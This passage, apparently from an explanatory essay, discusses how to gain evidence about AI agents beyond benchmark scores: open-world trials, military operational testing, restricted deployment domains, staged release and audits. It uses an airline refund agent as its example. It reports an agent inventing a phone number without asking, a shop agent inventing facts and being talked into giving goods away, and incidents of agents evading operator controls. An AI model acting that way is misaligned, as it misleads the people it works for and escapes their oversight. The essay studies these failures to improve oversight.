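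The supplier loses some sales with this version of the claim if its competitors keep advertising a single number. Journalists and managers may also drop the conditions when they repeat it. And an airline that needs to know how the agent handles fraud learns only that nobody tested it, so it still has to find out.

### Widening the test

One way to find out more is open-world evaluation, a long, realistic task that evaluators run in or near real conditions and judge mainly by reading closely what the system did. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish it from an ordinary benchmark along these dimensions:

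- **Openness.** The agent works with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration.** The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- **Number of tasks.** There are few enough for people to examine each one closely.
- **Human intervention.** People may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation.** The main evidence is a detailed reading of the agent's logs, not an average score.

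No single dimension determines whether an evaluation is open-world. For example, Kapoor and colleagues count an experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game as open-world, although it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task with human help and close observation.

Their own first experiment was the iPhone app. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and ran it in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. Two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything, exposed faults in the setup. Preparing the environment took about eight hours of human work and $50.

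In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and complete the submission. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and the other, over the forgotten credentials, was avoidable.

Nearly all of the roughly $1,000 cost came from checking the review status. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to helper agents and started keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

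The logs and the finished app contained information that the result "published" leaves out. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had formatting errors, so Apple's approval was a weak sign of quality. The agent asked for help with its credentials but invented a phone number without asking. Kapoor and colleagues suspect their instructions encouraged this, because they had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. Even an open test therefore holds some conditions fixed. Apple also raised no serious objection to the app, so the run provides no evidence about how the agent would handle a rejection.

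An agent that succeeds in its only attempt may have a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues point out that runs are hard to reproduce and models are hard to rank. They add that results from different years are hard to compare because the internet changes. An agent tested next year might find a description of this year's experiment online. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and even automated reading may miss something important.

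An airline can learn more from an experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop. Kapoor and colleagues describe how real customers exposed weaknesses that a cooperative simulated customer never would. In the first phase, the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, but journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving everything away. Nobody knows how often an airline's customers would try to manipulate its agent in this way.

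Evaluators can also widen a test in one respect and leave it closed in others. In ARIA, a programme to assess AI's risks and impacts, NIST studies models and people as a combined system, and five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports a plan to test models in the real workflows of US federal agencies. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes another NIST programme that keeps the test data secret from developers, which helps against leaks but not against unrealistic questions.

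### Operational testing in the US armed forces

US law has long required the Defense Department to test weapons in conditions close to those of actual use. It defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users, to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable. A major weapon can't go into full production without this test, and an assessment based only on computer models doesn't count. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in roles they would also have in combat. An airline following the same rule would have its ordinary desk staff test the AI agent without the supplier's engineers present.

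Congress also created an independent office in 1983 to oversee these tests and report on them. The services run the tests but also want the weapons, so they have an interest in the result. The office answers directly to the defense secretary and to Congress.

A 2023 directive also requires evidence that autonomous weapons will work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to them. If such a weapon changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again. In December 2024, the department added a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

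Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He called the work redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. The law still requires testing, and the services still have their own test organisations. But the order left about half as many people to examine the services' plans and results while the department was buying more systems that change with every software update. We can't yet measure how this affected the quality of testing. A lack of reported problems would be poor evidence that there were none, because the office that lost the staff is responsible for reporting them.

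Operational testing is slow and expensive, and it usually comes late, when a program already has powerful supporters. It also depends on whether the testers can imitate the enemy, and for the F-35 they could do that only in simulation.

### Restricting the deployment

A company can restrict a system to the conditions it has tested instead of making the test more like the world. Engineers who build automated vehicles call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which can specify places, roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless taxi that works only on mapped streets in a few cities does not need to be able to drive over a mountain pass in a snowstorm.

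Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, has the most evidence. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, nearly 100 times the distance Google's fleet had covered in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 80% fewer with any injury, than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

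This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The miles come from real streets with real passengers, and the comparison uses local human drivers and not the national average. On injuries, 127 million miles is far more than the few million that Kalra and Paddock had calculated for showing parity with human drivers. Deaths are different. At the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and the chance of seeing none at all would be

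e^(−1.4) ≈ 25%

Even a perfect record would therefore have been weak evidence that the self-driving cars are less deadly than human drivers. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued for years that it is too early to draw conclusions about deaths.

Critics also point out that Waymo's own staff produced the main comparisons, although the company publishes data that others can check. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so analysts must estimate how many human crashes are missing from the records. The right group of human drivers to compare against also depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis may reasonably compare them with all its drivers, including those who drive drunk, but a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional needs a comparison with sober professionals.

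The evidence also applies only to the domain it came from. Waymo began carrying public riders on freeways in November 2025, so the miles driven up to September are weak evidence about those trips.

Events inside the permitted domain can still surprise the designers. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Waymo's competitor Cruise, which was on a permitted street at a permitted time. The driverless car braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In Austin, the school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in the autumn of 2025, in some cases after a software update that was meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December.

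Counting miles can miss failures that arise when many cars need help at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they made thousands of such crossings that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. When much of the city lost power, so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and stationary taxis blocked the streets until Waymo suspended the service. A thousand separate encounters with a dead light would not have revealed this problem, because remote staff could have answered each request promptly.

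Restricting a system to a narrow domain loses the company customers, and the restriction works only if the system recognises when it has left that domain. For example, rain may turn to snow during a drive. The boundary is harder to see for an airline's AI agent, because what looks like a simple refund request may turn out, ten messages later, to involve a dead passenger and a disputed inheritance.

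### Releasing gradually and watching

In a staged release, a company gives a system to a few users and extends access if the results are good. How much this helps depends on the kind of fault. An error that affects one request in 1,000 at random will first occur, on average, after 1,000 requests, whether the system handles them in a day or in 100 days. A slow release therefore does not reduce the number of customers who encounter the error before anyone could detect it.

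Giving the agent only a small share of requests does reduce the number of customers who encounter a fault after it first appears. If the airline's staff need three days to notice the fault and switch the agent off, an agent with all 1,000 daily requests handles 3,000 more in that time, while one with 1% of them handles 30. The difference is greatest when an update breaks everything at once, for example by making the agent pay every refund twice.

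Companies also have to decide what to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into questions such as whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is dependable, how people respond to it, and whether it is secure. Established methods are still scarce. Participants found it hard to detect gradual changes in performance, and organisations share little information about incidents. The report collects what practitioners find difficult and does not measure how well any form of monitoring works.

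Aviation has a confidential system in which pilots and others report mistakes and near misses, and Princeton University recommends something similar for AI. American guidance so far is narrower. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for incidents in which agents evade their operators' controls. The practices cover training and evaluation, so they offer little help to an airline whose deployed agent refunds the wrong customers.

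Many companies would like software to recognise unfamiliar requests and pass them to a person. To test such a detector, the airline has to invent or collect unfamiliar requests. Suppose its engineers write gibberish, legal threats and questions about hotels, and the detector flags 90% of these and 5% of ordinary requests. If 4% of real requests are of a new kind, the airline might expect the detector to let a tenth of those through to the agent, or 0.4% of all requests.

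But 90% is a benchmark score, and expecting the same rate in use is another closed-world assumption. Real requests of a new kind may look ordinary. For example, a thief who bought a ticket with a stolen card may politely ask for a refund to a different account. If the detector catches only 20% of the new kinds that turn up, 3.2% of all requests go undetected, eight times as many as expected. A separate team could devise the new test requests in secret, as Kejriwal recommends, but it could still include only the kinds it had thought of.

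Random audits avoid part of this problem because nobody has to predict what the failures will look like. If staff choose 300 unflagged conversations at random, check what happened to each customer, and find no failures, the failure rate among unflagged conversations in that period was probably below 1%. The method still depends on staff recognising a failure when they see one.

### An agent with a score of 96%

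The airline can now combine the four responses. It could plan its assessment with a draft NIST framework for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The numbers below are invented to illustrate the kind of evidence that would justify each step.

| Release | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
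|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Propose answers that customers never see, while staff handle the requests | The benchmark score, stated with its limits |
| Supervised use | Talk to customers, with an employee approving every action | A random sample of about 1,000 real requests, with results acceptable for each type |
| Limited independence | Pay refunds of up to $200 to single passengers who write in English, on normal days | 3,000 reviewed refunds of this kind with no serious error |
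| Wider independence | Handle one further kind of request, such as group bookings | New evidence for that kind, and good audits of the existing ones |

The benchmark score is enough to justify the silent trial because a wrong proposal in the trial harms nobody. If the agent's proposals are right for 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the airline has an estimate of 90%, give or take about 1.9 points. This is lower than 96% but more useful because it applies to the airline's own mix of requests. However, the trial doesn't test how customers would talk to the agent, because experienced staff asked the questions. This limitation deserves attention because patients in the medical study left out symptoms.

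Supervised use exposes the system to real customers, but it also depends on the supervisors, who may approve everything after a week of correct proposals. The airline can check for this by inserting wrong proposals, which the payment system is set to block if a supervisor approves them. Supervisors who catch 80% of these planted errors will probably miss some real ones too.

For independent use, suppose a serious error means paying someone who is not entitled to the money. If reviewers check 3,000 refunds and find no such error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the error rate. If supervisors catch only 80% of errors, the bound rises to about 0.125%. If they find one error, the airline needs about 4,700 cases to support the original 0.1%. At 600 suitable requests a day, collecting 3,000 would take five days, but the airline should spread them over several weeks because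 five days in a row might miss the end of the month or a school holiday. At five minutes each, the 3,000 reviews take 250 hours.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the cap. At 600 refunds a day, it allows up to 0.6 wrong payments a day, which at $200 each comes to at most

0.6 × $200 × 365 ≈ $44,000 a year

If the airline raised the cap to $20,000 and every wrong payment reached it, keeping the same limit on losses would require an error rate 100 times lower, and about 300,000 error-free test cases to support it. Tightly restricting the deployment therefore keeps the necessary test small enough to be practical. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because a clever customer could talk the agent out of following an instruction. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend this separation between proposing an action and authorising it. They would automate low-risk actions, but require human confirmation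 for medium-risk ones and independent verification for high-risk ones.

A storm takes the agent outside its domain. On a normal day, staff handle the 400 requests that the agent isn't allowed to handle. If mass cancellations bring 5,000 requests and the agent has to hand all of them to staff, they face more than 12 times their usual work. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar surge in the power cut. An airline that has cut its desk staff to suit normal days needs another plan for storms, such as borrowing trained staff from other departments. It could also run the agent on records from past storms, without carrying out its decisions, to find out whether the agent could safely handle some of the simple refunds. Those records would cover only the kinds of storm that have already happened.

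Group bookings need separate evidence, because the agent passed only 84% of them in the benchmark. Thousands of successful single refunds are not evidence that it has improved on group bookings. If the supplier releases a new version, the airline can first rerun the original benchmark to check for new failures and then return the agent to supervision for a while.

The airline should also decide in advance when to withdraw permission. If staff audit 20 random refunds a day, they will check about 600 a month. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would expect to find 0.6 serious errors a month, and would find three or more in only about 2% of months. Three in one month would be a good reason to put the agent back under supervision while staff find out what changed.
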